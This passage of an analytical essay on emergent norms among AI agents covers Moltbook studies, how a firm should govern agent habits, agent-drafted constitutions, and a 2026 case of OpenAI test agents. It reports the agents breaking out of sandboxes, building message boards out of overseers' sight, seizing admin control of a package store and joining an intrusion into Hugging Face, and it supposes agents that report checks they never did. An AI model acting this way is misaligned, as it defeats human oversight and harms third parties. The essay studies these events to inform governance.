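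There are reasons to doubt that they did. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that 91.4 per cent of authors never returned to their own threads, so most would not have replied to a warning and may never have read it. Agents also almost never used downvotes, the simplest sanction available. Only 1,084 of 6.7 million comments received one. In the MoltNet data, about two thirds of posts got no comments.

Li, Li and Zhou tested directly whether reactions change behaviour. They divided each agent's posts into batches of ten and asked whether the next batch moved closer in meaning to the posts that had scored best and away from those that had scored worst. The real scores predicted the agent's next posts no better than randomly shuffled scores did. Commenting on a post had no measurable effect either, since an agent's next twenty posts were, on average, no more similar to that post than its previous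 twenty had been.

This conflicts with another MoltNet result. Feng, Huang and colleagues compared each agent's posts before and after its most popular one, and found that 71 per cent of agents moved away from the persona in their profile. They concluded that social rewards change what agents write. But they had no comparison group, and agents in their data drifted from their personas during their first week, so later posts would fit the persona less well even if votes had no effect. The shuffled scores guard against this error, which makes the finding of no adaptation more convincing.

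Li, Li and Zhou measured meaning and wording, so they could have missed an agent that learned to stop posting passwords but kept writing about the same topics in the same style. It is also unclear whether the agents could remember their scores. Li, Li and Zhou describe Moltbook agents as having memory, while Zerhoudi and colleagues write that they kept none between sessions. If the harness never showed an agent its past scores, the agent had no chance to adapt to them. The same model might behave differently if its harness showed it those scores.

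### Separating people from agents

Ning Li tried to identify human influence from the timing of posts. An agent woken by its heartbeat should post at fairly even intervals, while one told to post by a person will do so at irregular times. For each account, Li divided the standard deviation of the gaps between posts by their average length. Accounts scoring below 0.5 counted as autonomous and those above 1 as human-influenced. By this measure, 15.3 per cent of the accounts that could be classified were autonomous and 54.8 per cent were human-influenced, with the rest in between. However, 82 per cent of all authors had posted too rarely to classify.

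The method probably misses many autonomous agents, because an agent can decide at each heartbeat not to post. If an agent posts with probability p at each heartbeat, independently of what it did before, its score is √(1 − p). The method classifies it as autonomous only if it posts at more than three quarters of its heartbeats. An agent that posts at half of them scores 0.71, which puts it in the middle group even if no person intervenes.

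Li's main support for the method comes from the outage after the security breach, when Moltbook reset every agent's login and owners had to reconnect their agents by hand. Li argues that agents under close human control should have come back first. Of the accounts that posted in the first six hours, 87.7 per cent had irregular timing, compared with 36.9 per cent overall.

This would be a useful natural experiment if the details held up, but they don't:

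- **The outage itself makes regular agents look irregular.** An agent that posted every four hours, ten times before a 68-hour outage and ten times after it, would score nearly 2, far into the human range. Li's first version of the paper describes calculating the score from all of an account's gaps, with no allowance for the outage. Agents returning from before the outage would then look human-influenced whoever controlled them.
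- **The paper gives two opposite accounts of the restart.** It also reports that the autonomous share rose from 9.2 per cent before the outage to 47.9 per cent in the days after it, and explains this by saying that heartbeat agents needed no reconnection and so returned first.
- **The dates are inconsistent.** Li gives the length of the outage as 44 hours, but the stated start and end times are about 68 hours apart. The data also include comments from 2 February, when the site was supposedly offline.

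Li's first version reported other support for the method, finding that accounts with irregular timing were more likely to have throwaway owner accounts and to post promotional material. Neither link was statistically significant in the revision five days later, after Li added more data.

Li's best-known conclusion is that none of six viral phenomena, including Crustafarianism, began with a clearly autonomous agent. This is weak evidence that humans started them, because only four of the six originators could be classified by timing. If 15 per cent of accounts are autonomous, four accounts picked at random would include no autonomous ones about half the time.

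The evidence of mass automation by a few people is much better. Four accounts wrote 32 per cent of the comments Li had collected by 5 February, almost all of them on that day. When two of these accounts commented on the same post, their comments were typically 12 seconds apart, a pattern very unlikely among independent agents. Together with the 88 agents per owner, this shows that counting accounts greatly overstates the number of independent participants.

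Anyone running a similar site could avoid most of this guesswork by recording what triggered each post: the heartbeat, a reply from another agent or an instruction from the owner. The harness would have to supply this information, and the site would need some protection against owners who falsify it.

### Which findings show a norm

None of the Moltbook studies shows that agents conform because of how others react. Feng, Huang and colleagues found both similar posts and complaints, but no link between them. Manik and Wang found warnings with no known effect. Li, Li and Zhou ran the most relevant test and found no effect of reactions on what agents wrote.

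The strongest remaining candidate comes from Li, Han and colleagues. Posts that resembled the rest of their community tended to get higher scores, and agents that wrote such posts stayed active longer. If low scores drove the other agents away, reactions would maintain the pattern without any individual agent adapting. But a low score doesn't itself switch an agent off. Its owner might do so after losing interest, and the norm would then depend partly on people. Writing quality may also explain the higher scores, if better-written posts were both more typical and more popular.

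Moltbook could test this by hiding scores from a random half of agents and owners, then comparing how long the two halves stay. It could test the effect of warnings by randomly delaying some of them and counting how many instructions each author posts in the meantime. Outside researchers can only compare authors who received a warning with similar authors who didn't, which is weaker evidence.

These results don't contradict those from the naming game, because agents in that game had a record of past encounters and gained points by matching. Moltbook agents rarely had a second exchange with the same partner and had no clear reason to match anyone. Norms may still have formed in a few small communities, but averages over thousands of agents would hide them.

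### Harm without norms

De Mooy, an independent researcher, argues that the harm Moltbook was already causing was more urgent than the dispute over emergence, and that rules designed to evaluate one model at a time could not deal with it. Her examples include malicious agents that recruited others into cryptocurrency scams, and the exposed keys. She accepts that the site was largely people acting through agents, and that the agents showed little sign of adapting to one another. She still calls for regulators or groups of organisations to monitor patterns across many systems, and for developers to disclose which models' outputs they train on.

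She is right that harm doesn't require a norm. *Got a Secret?* (2026) describes simulated groups in which agents volunteered personal details after others had done so, and explicit instructions to withhold information didn't prevent leaks. Seeing the other messages was enough to prompt disclosure, whether or not the agents had adopted a norm. On Moltbook, a lack of norms may have increased the harm. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that agents posted working credentials, such as API keys, and attribute the lack of moderation partly to the absence of real social interaction.

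Her examples support her proposals less well. The exposed database was an ordinary security failure by one company, and a security audit could have found it without any study of how agents interact. The scams are a better example because they spread from agent to agent. But posting limits and filters on Moltbook worked at once, which favours them as a simpler first step than monitoring the whole industry.

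Governors can therefore stop a leak or a scam without first settling whether a norm exists. To prevent the behaviour from returning, however, they need to know what sustains it. Suspending one owner's accounts would stop a bot farm, but stopping a habit that came from the checklist would require rewriting the checklist.

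## Deciding whether an emergent norm is a precedent to govern

Whoever governs a group of agents may be unsure how to respond to a behaviour even after it passes every test for a norm. For example, an accounting firm might run forty agents that pay suppliers' invoices. After a month, the agents might have developed three habits that nobody at the firm asked for. They name every file by supplier, date and amount. When two agents try to take the same invoice, the one that claimed it first keeps it. Most of them also skip a slow check that compares the bank details on an invoice with the supplier's registered account.

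A governor can respond to each habit in five ways.

| Response | What the governor does | Effect on later cases |
|---|---|---|
| **Leave it alone** | Makes no ruling and plans no review | None intended |
| **Watch it** | Records the habit and sets a date or event that will reopen the question | Keeps the decision open |
| **Write it into the rules** | Makes the habit compulsory | New agents must follow it, even if a better practice turns up |
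| **Restrict it** | Allows the habit within limits, such as invoices under £500 | Similar habits will probably get similar limits |
| **Forbid it** | Orders the agents to stop and, if possible, blocks the habit in software | Similar habits start out under suspicion |

Writing a habit into the rules, restricting it or forbidding it sets a precedent for governors, because people will expect similar cases to be decided the same way. Leaving a habit alone can also set a precedent by accident, if operators take silence for approval. The choice among these responses depends partly on how established the habit already is and partly on whether there is any reason to respect it.

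### How one case can set a pattern

In his 1969 book on convention, David Lewis explained precedent as a source of salience, meaning whatever makes one solution stand out from others that would work equally well. Suppose two friends ran into each other at a café yesterday and need to meet again today, but cannot phone each other. Each has a reason to return to the café because each expects the other to. Yesterday's meeting may have been luck, but as they keep meeting there, each success gives them more reason to expect the next. A governor therefore cannot dismiss a habit just because it began by accident.

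Lewis also pointed out that a fictional precedent works as well as a real one. If one friend had told the other a story about two people who lost each other in the subway and met at a certain station, both might go to that station. Language models sometimes record things that never happened. If an agent's notes describe a handover that did not take place and other agents read them, the false entry can start a practice just as a true one could.

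A single precedent is also ambiguous. Suppose Ann rang Ben yesterday, the line failed and Ann rang back. Today Ben rings Ann and the line fails again. Yesterday's case could mean that Ann rings back, or that the original caller does. Lewis thought that further cases usually settle the ambiguity, because only one reading fits them all. At the accounting firm, the agent that claims an invoice first is often the one with the shortest queue. Some agents may be deferring to whichever agent claims first and others to the one with the shortest queue, and the logs would look the same until a busy agent claimed an invoice first. A governor who turned the habit into a formal rule before then could easily choose the wrong one.

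Once a norm has formed, it tends to outlast the conditions that produced it. *The Evolution of Social Norms* (Young, 2015) describes how norms typically go unchanged for long periods and then shift suddenly. In the early 1960s, a change in American law made the expected benefits of retiring at any age between 62 and 65 roughly equal. Retirements still peaked at 65 until well into the 1990s, because people had come to regard that as the normal age. Foot binding lasted for centuries in China and then almost vanished within a generation.

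A norm that lasts may not be the best one available. Suppose each invoice passes through two of the firm's agents, paired at random, and the bank check works only if both do their half. If both check, each scores 4 points. An agent that skips its half always scores 3, because it finishes early. An agent that checks while its partner skips scores 0, because its work is wasted. If a share p of the other agents check, checking scores 4p on average, so it beats skipping only when p is above three quarters. Once ten of the forty agents skip, each remaining checker has only 29 checkers among its 39 possible partners, just under three quarters, so it does better by skipping too. To reverse the change, thirty agents would have to start checking at about the same time.

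Young's models also allow for mistakes and experiments. In one version, an agent chooses action x with probability

P(x) = e^(βU(x)) / Σ_y e^(βU(y))

U(x) is the benefit the agent expects from x, the sum covers all the actions it could take, and a larger β means the agent departs from the best choice less often. If β is 2, an agent whose partners all check will skip about 12 per cent of the time, while an agent whose partners all skip will check only about once in 400 choices. Over the long run, such a population spends nearly all its time skipping, although every agent would score more if they all checked. The calculation assumes that the agents respond to a score, which the firm's agents may never see. If they do respond to one, the habit is unlikely to correct itself without a governor's intervention.

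An earlier result is more favourable to leaving norms alone. *Conventional Contracts* (Young, 1998) models bargains in which each side expects the other to insist on customary terms. Over the long run, the two sides tended to reach terms that wasted little and gave neither side an extreme share. The results probably differ because there is no deal without an agreement, so a bargainer has no equivalent of skipping the check. Young's result also covers only the parties to the bargain. Pricing agents could reach terms that suit all of them at their customers' expense, and neither model includes the supplier whose payment goes to a fraudster.

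### Practice and acceptance

A firmly established habit may still create no obligation. International lawyers often have to distinguish habits from obligations, because much of their law is unwritten and grew out of what states did. The International Law Commission, a UN body that helps develop and codify international law, sets two conditions for a customary rule in its *Draft conclusions on identification of customary international law, with commentaries* (2018). States must follow a general practice, and they must accept it as law, which means acting out of a sense of legal right or obligation. Even a widespread and consistent practice binds nobody if states don't accept it as law, and is then called a usage. Belief without any supporting practice doesn't create a rule either, and amounts only to an aspiration.

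The Commission requires separate evidence for each condition, because conduct alone does not reveal the reason for it. Public statements and protests can show what a state accepts, as can a practice that the state keeps up against its own clear interests. Silence is weaker evidence, and it counts only if the state knew about the practice, had the time and ability to respond, and had some reason to, usually because the practice harmed it.

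AI agents easily meet the first condition, but the second is much harder for them. An agent asked why it leaves an invoice alone may write that agents must respect earlier claims, but this is weak evidence because a model can write that whether or not it would act on it. Under Anagnou and Salge's behavioural approach, a governor would instead look at how other agents treat one that breaks the pattern. The most suggestive result of this kind involves metanorms, or norms about enforcing norms. According to the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models*, agents in one simulation began, through conversation alone, to punish those that failed to punish rule breakers. That looks like treating a rule as binding. However, the simulation included vengefulness and boldness as variables, so it is weak evidence about agents that nobody has given such traits. The lawyers' test of conduct against self-interest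 is no easier to use, because it is often unclear what would count as a loss to an agent.

Better experiments might eventually show that agents treat some of their norms as binding. The legal analogy suggests that this would not be enough, because the right party has to accept the norm. Customary law arises mainly from the practice of states and sometimes of international organisations. The conduct of companies or private individuals can help in assessing that practice, but it does not create rules. The firm's agents are in a similar position, because they act on the firm's behalf and the firm has to answer to a supplier who doesn't get paid. The firm and the people its payments affect are the ones whose acceptance matters.

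A norm that emerges among agents is therefore best treated as a usage, a common practice that nobody has a duty to preserve. It is still useful evidence of what works. If the governor replaces the file-naming scheme, the agents have no grounds for complaint, although colleagues whose software reads the files may. The norm becomes a rule only when people with the authority to make rules adopt it, and they need reasons beyond the fact that the agents already follow it.

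The conditions on silence are even more useful. International law does not require a long time for a custom to form, as long as the practice is extensive and nearly uniform. Forty agents could produce ten thousand uniform examples in an afternoon, before any operator had looked at a log, so the operators' silence would not show that they accepted the practice. A firm could record when it told the responsible people about a habit, and count their silence as acceptance only after they have had a reasonable time to object.

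### Reasons to act early

Delay can make a norm harder to change. In a large laboratory experiment with people, Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Siegenthaler found that groups often kept harmful norms because their members wanted to avoid the cost of switching (*Predicting social tipping and norm change in controlled experiments*). Helping people reach a common understanding of the benefits of change made a switch more likely. AI agents interact much faster than people, and *Agentic AI* (2025) raises the concern that speed and scale will make harmful norms harder to correct once they are established.

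Copying adds a risk that has no close human equivalent. A habit can first persist in one agent's own notes. *Convention for One Thought* argues that a single person can hold a convention with their past and future selves, for example by always leaving the keys in the same bowl. An agent that reads its old notes can do the same without a group. A shared store, such as the message boards that OpenAI's agents improvised, can then spread the habit to others. A developer may also train a new model on the logs, and the habit can then appear in agents that never met the original group, as an emulated regularity that resetting memories will not remove. A governor who knows that a firm's logs will go into training therefore has until training begins to decide which habits to filter out.

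One objection is that software is easier to change than people. A government cannot directly change the age at which people expect to retire, but Moltbook changed its agents' behaviour by editing a checklist, and the accounting firm could clear its agents' memories overnight. The objection is largely right for a habit that exists only inside one firm's systems, and it weakens any argument that relies on human examples of lock-in.

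It is much weaker once anything outside depends on the habit. Young gives the example of Australia, where New South Wales and Victoria used different railway gauges. Either gauge would have worked well enough on its own, but trains between Sydney and Melbourne needed a mechanical switch until shortly before he wrote in 1996. If the firm's auditors and banks write software that reads its file names, the firm can still change its own agents overnight, but not everyone else's software. The time to decide is before outsiders start to rely on a habit, which may be long before it causes any trouble.

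### Reasons to wait

Acting early also means acting on worse evidence. Suppose the firm's monitoring software examines 200 regularities, of which 20 are norms that matter. If it correctly flags 90 per cent of those 20 and wrongly flags 10 per cent of the other 180, it will produce 18 true alarms and 18 false ones. If a governor made a rule for every alarm, half of the rules would be unnecessary, and the agents would still have to work under them.

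Some false alarms are caused by the system the agents run in. The agents may skip the bank check because the harness cancels any task that takes more than thirty seconds. An order to complete the check would then be impossible to follow, and the agents might respond by reporting checks they had not done. Changing the time limit would solve the problem without any ruling on norms. The investigation described earlier, in which a governor changes the conditions and reruns the agents, takes less effort than dealing with the effects of a mistaken rule.

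A ban can also destroy useful variety. Norms usually arise by trial and error, as Young emphasises, and groups that rarely meet often settle on different ones. If the firm's agents in Leeds and Lyon organise their work differently, the governor can compare late payments and lost files at the two offices. A uniform rule would end the comparison. But this is an experiment only if somebody measures the results, and suppliers never agreed to take part in it. Both are reasons to let agents experiment with file names but not with bank details.

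The most difficult objection is that adopting "first claim wins" as a rule gives it the firm's authority, even though nobody decided that it was the fairest way to treat suppliers. An operator who would have moved an urgent invoice to another agent may then hesitate, and a supplier who complains will hear that the delay is company policy.

One response is that people often follow rules that nobody made. *Finding Law* compares judges who identify customary law to editors who identify standard English: both can reliably recognise the norm but cannot change it at will. A norm should therefore not be rejected merely because nobody planned it. But English speakers shape the language by using it and can resist usages they dislike, whereas suppliers have no such influence over how the firm's agents divide up invoices.

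This matters more when the norm sorts people. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* describes a scenario in which welfare agencies' interacting agents drift into implicit social scoring. No official would have chosen the criteria, and applicants could not see them. Formal recognition would give the scheme the standing of public policy without the debate that normally requires. Kolt (2026) raises the same difficulty for law in general in *Superintelligence and Law*. Many theories base the legitimacy of legal institutions on their human origins, and AI agents that write, interpret and enforce rules would put that basis in doubt.

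In Engelsberg Ideas' *Moltbook's new society*, Lisa Klaassen says she thinks the danger of closed groups of agents is rigidity, because they follow whatever strategy prevails and cannot weigh conflicting values. Her evidence is thin, since she wrote a week after Moltbook opened and took its social life largely at face value. Her concern still applies to any governor who turns a habit among agents into a rule without providing for exceptions.

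The case for speed is about habits that are becoming harder to reverse, while the case for patience is mostly about permanent rules, so a temporary measure meets both concerns. For sixty days, the firm could require the bank check on payments above a certain amount while it finds out why agents skip it. If the habit turns out to be an artefact, the measure lapses. Temporary rules tend to become permanent through neglect, so the measure should end automatically unless someone renews it.

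### Building institutions before norms harden

Deciding case by case may be impractical when thousands of owners have agents on the same network. In *Governance by Design*, Ruan (2026) proposes building formal institutions first, so that emergent norms develop within them. Ruan focuses on OpenClaw agents and argues that their society is still simple enough to shape before its patterns "calcify".

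Ruan takes his design from the sociologist Talcott Parsons, who held that every lasting society must obtain resources, pursue common goals, keep its members working together and preserve its values. Dividing each of these four functions into the same four gives sixteen kinds of institution, including courts, legislatures and bodies that allocate investment. Human values are meant to constrain the rules, and the rules to constrain what agents may buy and sell. Under this scheme, a norm such as deferring to the first claim would go to a body that could compare it with those values, settle disputes about it and attach penalties.

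To see how much of this already exists, Ruan divided the sixteen kinds of institution into 64 functions and looked for public evidence of each in the OpenClaw network. He found evidence of at most 19 per cent of them, though the figure ranged from 17 to 30 per cent depending on how strictly he counted. The network had plenty of technical infrastructure but hardly any active governance, and nothing that coordinated its institutions.

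The figure depends heavily on the theory behind it. One of the sixteen categories is "kinship and socialization", and Ruan counts its absence from five existing governance frameworks as a gap, but it is far from obvious that software agents need anything like a family. A missing function is a reason to check for a problem, but a low score does not by itself show that there is one.

Ruan acknowledges another weakness. Parsons assumed that societies tend towards integration, but deceptive agents may treat institutions as obstacles to get around. Ruan answers that the design specifies what a society of agents needs and does not predict that they will comply, so enforcement has to withstand agents that attack it. Most of the practical work remains to be done.

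A smaller version of his central idea still holds despite these criticisms. The accounting firm doesn't need sixteen institutions, but it would benefit from a known place to report a new habit, a person who must answer within a set time, and a record of past rulings. It can set these up before it knows which habits will appear, and having them would reduce the pressure to rule on each habit as soon as someone notices it.

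### When agents write the rules themselves

A more radical option is to ask the agents what their rules should be. Ricaud and Galushko (2026), in *Can AI agents make law?*, tested how well language models can draft constitutions for an imagined community of AI agents. In each session, one of six model families played every character in a debate, with roles such as an Idealist, a Pragmatist and a Libertarian. A Secretary compiled the text, and the characters voted on each clause. Half the sessions added a domineering character called the Hegemon. The sessions were also split evenly between a world that humans could visit and a world of chatbots alone.

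The 40 sessions produced 627 clauses. Some provisions appeared in nearly every draft, including protection from arbitrary termination, a minimum supply of computing resources, due process and special care for vulnerable agents. A ban on "digital slavery" appeared in all 40. Almost no one except the Hegemon opposed these shared provisions.

Ricaud and Galushko trace much of the core directly to the task prompt, and other parts resemble human constitutions the models had learned from, so the agreement may not reflect norms that the agents hold in common. Beyond the core, the drafts depended strongly on the model. Z-AI devoted half its clauses to freedom of thought and expression, compared with 12 per cent for GPT-OSS. File names also affected the drafts, because the software loaded the characters in alphabetical order and the Global Digital Rights Expert therefore always spoke first. It supplied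 36 per cent of the clauses whose source the researchers could identify, while most of the other characters supplied about 15 per cent each.

Clauses about humans appeared in 9 of the 20 sessions set in a world with human visitors and in 4 of the 20 without. The gap is in the expected direction, but chance would produce one at least this large about one time in six if the setting made no difference. The low totals are more informative than the gap, since most drafts had no provisions for humans even when the scenario included them. Only 33 clauses in the whole collection mentioned humans, and Gemini wrote 18 of them. The prompt had not listed humans among the subjects for rights and obligations, and the agents seldom added them. Ricaud and Galushko conclude that human accountability has to be written into the brief.

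The drafts were also weakest on the points a governor would most need them to settle. Of 49 clauses about agents altering themselves, 41 granted a right to do so and none banned it. No draft distinguished ordinary learning from an agent rewriting its own objectives. Ending an agent was the most common subject, with 86 clauses, but only 18 of them specified who could do it. Several clauses required an agent's consent before anyone restored it to an earlier state, but none addressed whether that consent would still bind the restored version. These weaknesses may be partly due to the debate format, which left little room for working out procedures.

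In the terms of customary law, the accounting firm's agents have a practice without acceptance, whereas the constitutional assemblies produced only statements of principle. Nobody has shown that agents would follow the clauses they voted for. The votes are also doubtful evidence of conviction, because the Hegemons played by Mistral and Elephant Alpha approved every provision, including those their character should have opposed.

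A governor could still use agents to draft rules. Many of the clauses were competent, and a few combined legal and technical ideas in ways a human lawyer might not have. The experiment suggests using several model families, varying the order in which characters speak and listing the people whose interests the text must protect. People would then have to supply the missing procedures and decide whether to adopt the result. If the firm asked its agents to propose rules for paying invoices, it should expect sensible provisions on sharing work, but perhaps nothing about what happens to an unpaid supplier unless it asked for that.

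### Five criteria and three habits

Whoever holds the authority to decide needs a way to sort habits without a full study of each. Five questions cover most of what the theory and the evidence bring up:

- **Who bears the cost?** A cost that falls on people outside the group needs attention soonest, because neither the agents nor their operators have much reason to correct it.
- **How far has it spread?** The number of agents matters less than whether the habit has reached shared stores, training data or other organisations' software.
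- **Is it reversible?** The governor should ask separately about the habit and about its effects.
- **Is it legible to people?** Someone outside the group should be able to see the habit in the records, understand it and find out who answers for it.
- **Do agents punish deviation?** Punishment suggests that the group will resist change, and that an agent following a human's exception may suffer for it.

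Legibility has a legal side that technical records often miss. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) point out in *Law at the Speed of AI* that current protocols can show that an agent had technical permission to act, but not who is legally responsible or what legal authority the agent acted under. Logs may therefore show a habit clearly but leave these legal questions unanswered.

The table applies the questions to the three habits at the accounting firm, with some invented details added.

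| | Shared file-naming scheme | Deferring to the first claim | Skipping the slow check |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who bears the cost?** | Almost nobody | Suppliers, if an agent claims an invoice and then stalls | Suppliers and the firm, if money goes to a fraudster |
| **Spread** | All forty agents, and the auditors plan to rely on it | All forty agents | Most agents, and the logs will go into training next month |
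| **Reversibility** | Easy now, harder once the auditors' software depends on it | Easy | The habit is reversible, but a payment may not be |
| **Legibility** | Clear from the file names | Clear from the list of claims | Poor, because a skipped check leaves no entry |
| **Punishment** | None, although other agents overlook misnamed files | Agents stop sharing work with one that takes a claimed invoice | None, although an agent that checks alone falls behind |
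| **Response** | **Write it into the rules** | **Restrict it** | **Forbid it** |

Without the auditors, the firm would do well to leave the file-naming scheme alone. It works, it harms nobody and the firm could change it in an evening. The auditors' plans justify a ruling because outsiders need to know that the scheme will stay the same, and the firm should fix any faults before the auditors build on it. For instance, the amount in each file name might reveal confidential prices to anyone who sees a list of files.

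Deferring to the first claim prevents two agents from paying the same invoice, so banning it would probably do more harm than good. However, an agent might claim an invoice and then crash. The firm could make every claim expire after two hours and let an operator reassign urgent invoices at any time. It would also have to address the punishment, because reassignment won't work in practice if agents refuse to work with one that took over an invoice on an operator's orders. Marking the reassignment in the list of claims might prevent this, and the firm could test whether it does.

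Skipping the bank check fails almost every criterion. Outsiders would bear part of any loss, the money may be unrecoverable, and the records obscure what happened. The firm should have its payment software refuse any invoice without a completed check, because an instruction alone would leave each agent with the same reason to skip it. It should also keep the affected logs out of training and find out why the check is slow. The firm can take these steps before anyone proves that the habit is a norm.

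Different facts would change these answers. If the slow check only confirmed the spelling of a street name, the firm could watch the habit for a month and might then abolish the check. If agents at other companies also deferred to the first claim, a two-hour limit at one firm could cause clashes with the rest. The questions have no fixed weights, and adding up a score would hide the most important difference, between a nuisance the firm can undo and a permanent loss.

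A ruling should also give its reason, so that the next governor can tell which other cases it covers. If the reason for the ban is that a payment to the wrong account may be impossible to recover, the ban also covers skipping a check on a supplier's identity, but it need not cover skipping a check on the spelling of a street name.

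## The OpenAI message boards of 2026: a first case left ungoverned

Between May and July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was training and testing began leaving one another messages in places nobody had set up for the purpose. Staff noticed this at least twice before any serious harm occurred. As far as the published accounts show, nobody with authority over all the agents decided whether to allow it. By mid-July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on one of these message boards, and about 700 of them had joined an intrusion into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

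The fullest evidence on the agents' conduct is in the nonprofit METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by two METR staff members and one from Redwood Research. They analysed about 1,300 agent transcripts, almost all from 7 July or later. OpenAI set the date range and excluded its own handling of the incident from the review. OpenAI itself is therefore the main source on what its staff knew in May and June.

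### Who knew what, and when

OpenAI runs such agents in sandboxes, computing environments meant to cut them off from the internet and usually from one another. The agents could still install software from a package store, an internal server that many runs shared. They could also leave text there for other agents to read. Over the following weeks, they exploited weaknesses in the store to reach the internet.

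On 12 May, an agent in a training run needed a data file it couldn't reach, so it left a note in the store asking any agent that had the file to upload it. From the next day, according to OpenAI's technical report, other agents found such notes and added their own. Nobody at OpenAI seems to have known. A single note doesn't establish a pattern, so treating the case as a precedent at this stage would have required little more than recording what agents wrote to shared servers and assigning someone to read it.

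Around 26 May, an internal team noticed that an agent was using the board and that agents were reaching the internet without permission. By the criteria for a precedent, the case already needed a ruling. The habit was spreading through a shared store, and OpenAI was still training the agents, so any trick that earned a reward could become part of the model. Someone needed to write the case down and take it to a person with authority over every run, who would decide whether agents with separate tasks may talk through a channel nobody gave them. OpenAI has not said publicly whom the team told.

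On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alarm about agents scanning the research network. Responders traced the activity to a run of ExploitGym, a test in which agents try to break into sample programs, and found that the agents were using the store as a message board. On-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop.

That advice may have looked reasonable for a single run, but it was also the first known decision about agents organising across runs, and in practice it let them continue. To set a precedent, someone would also have had to decide whether OpenAI wanted any run to behave this way. Someone on call on a Saturday can't settle that question and needs a named person to pass it to.

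A week later, the agents' traffic crashed the store. Responders found that agents had taken administrator control of it, so they took it offline, revoked credentials and built a replacement. This wiped the message board as a side effect. The leaders of the response did not realise that the board existed or why it mattered, even though responders had identified it eight days before. The repairs dealt with the outage and the break-in but did not address the agents' habit of looking for one another. Cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July. If the board had been recorded as a first case, restarting could have depended on showing that the agents had dropped this habit.

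On 8 July the agents built a new board in a different form. Some of them ran on a model that OpenAI had trained while the first board was in use. Clearing the store had removed the messages but not anything the model had learned. OpenAI's staff had no alarm to alert them that the board was back, though a recorded precedent would have given them a reason to set one.

The most intense phase of the intrusion into Hugging Face began on 11 July. The day before, an agent had shared working Hugging Face logins that it had found exposed on the public internet. METR examined 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, and found that over 90 per cent soon joined in. Early on 12 July a large share of the agents, including all the main coordinators of the attack, stopped at the same moment. METR does not know why, but suspects an outside process ended them.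 Hugging Face shut out the rest on 13 July and disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, as a customer asking whether its own data was safe.

On 19 July, an alert at OpenAI flagged unusual account activity inside the company's own systems. Staff began stopping the ExploitGym runs within hours, linked them to Hugging Face on 20 July and told the public on 21 July, nearly eight weeks after the internal team first saw a board. Setting a precedent at this point required preserving the evidence, telling everyone affected and searching for similar cases elsewhere.

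### What the agents agreed on

The July board started when an agent that had concluded its task was impossible asked for help. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. Excluding files, just over half of the messages METR could sort shared information or ideas, and about a quarter asked for something. Only about one in twenty dealt with coordination, but these included the conventions most relevant to governance.

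| Convention | Purpose | How well it held |
|---|---|---|
| **"zz" at the start of a message** | Puts the message at the top of the list that agents read | Almost universal |
| **Message types**, such as ASK, ANSWER and OFFER | Show what the writer wants | Common from the first night |
| **Mailboxes** | Keep one agent's replies together | The first attracted no messages, but later ones spread |
| **HOLD and STOP** | Ask others to pause | Some agents waited and others carried on |
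| **VETO** | Blocks a proposal | Sometimes decisive, sometimes a formality |
| **Owner** | Reserves a shared file or job for one agent | Often respected, but agents also overwrote one another's work |
| **Signed messages** | Prove who wrote something | 19 agents signed 429 messages, and readers did not always check |

Some of these began by accident. The agent that founded the board may have chosen "zz" because it had just seen an entry whose name started that way. At least two agents invented mailboxes. One made a mailbox on the evening of 9 July, but nobody used it. About five hours later another agent, apparently unaware of the first, made its own and told others how to use it. It tried to reply to a colleague through a mailbox, but the colleague didn't have one yet. The next day, another agent looked at a mailbox someone else had made seven minutes earlier and copied the idea.

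Signing was the last practice to emerge, on 13 July, after one agent admitted posting under another's name by mistake. A later group of agents rediscovered the board and took up signing from the messages there. A practice can therefore outlive the runs that produced it if the shared store survives.

In one case, an agent explicitly followed a precedent. A team had agreed that only one agent, B, could write to a shared file. The file disappeared and B did not respond. Agent D had a copy but hesitated to break the rule. It recalled that agent C had once waited a while and then restored a file in an emergency, and in its reasoning D called this a "precedent". D announced a countdown and restored the file when nobody objected. B thanked it on returning. Elsewhere, an agent allowed about 40 seconds for vetoes on a riskier proposal and then went ahead. Silence over so short a period was not evidence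 of consent, just as a state's silence is not when it had no time to respond.

The agents also divided up the work. Some looked for weaknesses, others searched for credentials, and others recruited. An agent known as PHASEONE[big] (OpenAI withheld part of the name) took over the founder's notes and began assigning jobs to avoid duplicated effort. While active, it sent about a tenth of all assignments on the board. Of 30 agents that METR sampled at random, nine had at some point received work that traced back to it. The sample is small, so the true share could be anywhere from about a sixth to nearly a half. PHASEONE[big]'s leadership was temporary, and its role shrank as other agents took charge of the Hugging Face attack.

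### Conventions with little enforcement

The "zz" prefix hardly needed enforcing, because a message without it ended up far down a very long list. HOLD and VETO are a harder test of whether agents will follow a norm without enforcement, since an agent in a hurry may gain by ignoring them.

There is little evidence that agents enforced these conventions. One agent noted that many others were breaking a hold but kept to it anyway. Another complained that a second agent had ignored its requests to pause and was still blocking its work. A third found its files changed, called the culprit reckless or malign, and decided to change them back and post a veto. None of the cases METR describes in detail shows agents shutting out an offender or refusing to help it afterwards. METR counted how often agents used these conventions, but not how often they obeyed them or what happened after a breach. Simon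 also concludes that showing a norm was enforced would require a systematic analysis of responses to violations.

The closest the agents came to sanctioning one another was pressing a volunteer to keep its promise. Recruiters asked agents with little time left to try experiments that would probably ruin their own chances, so that the rest could learn from the results. When one volunteer tried to delay its experiment by two hours, another agent urged it to keep its commitment. The volunteer reasoned that going ahead was fairer, though METR could not confirm that it went ahead.

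Most agents had other reasons to take part. METR examined 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour for recruitment and found that 97 hoped to learn how the test scored them. Only 25 were following an assignment or a division of labour, and 21 wanted to help their peers or the group. An AI system made these classifications and METR did not check them closely, but the gap is large enough to suggest that expected benefit drew in more agents than social pressure did.

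The wipe in early July accidentally served as a rerun test, and the board returned in another form. However, the repairs had also changed what agents could do in the store, so the boards before and after the wipe are not strictly comparable. Agents invented the mailbox separately, which suggests that agents facing the same crowded list may reach the same answer without following anyone. About 95 per cent of the agents in the attack ran on a single model. Human software teams also routinely use words such as "hold" and "owner", so part of the pattern is probably an emulated regularity.

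METR's account may also overstate the coordination. The transcripts were so long that the investigators relied on AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model in the attack, to read them. They warn that these agents may have exaggerated how impressive and coordinated the activity was.

### Dissent, and nobody told a person

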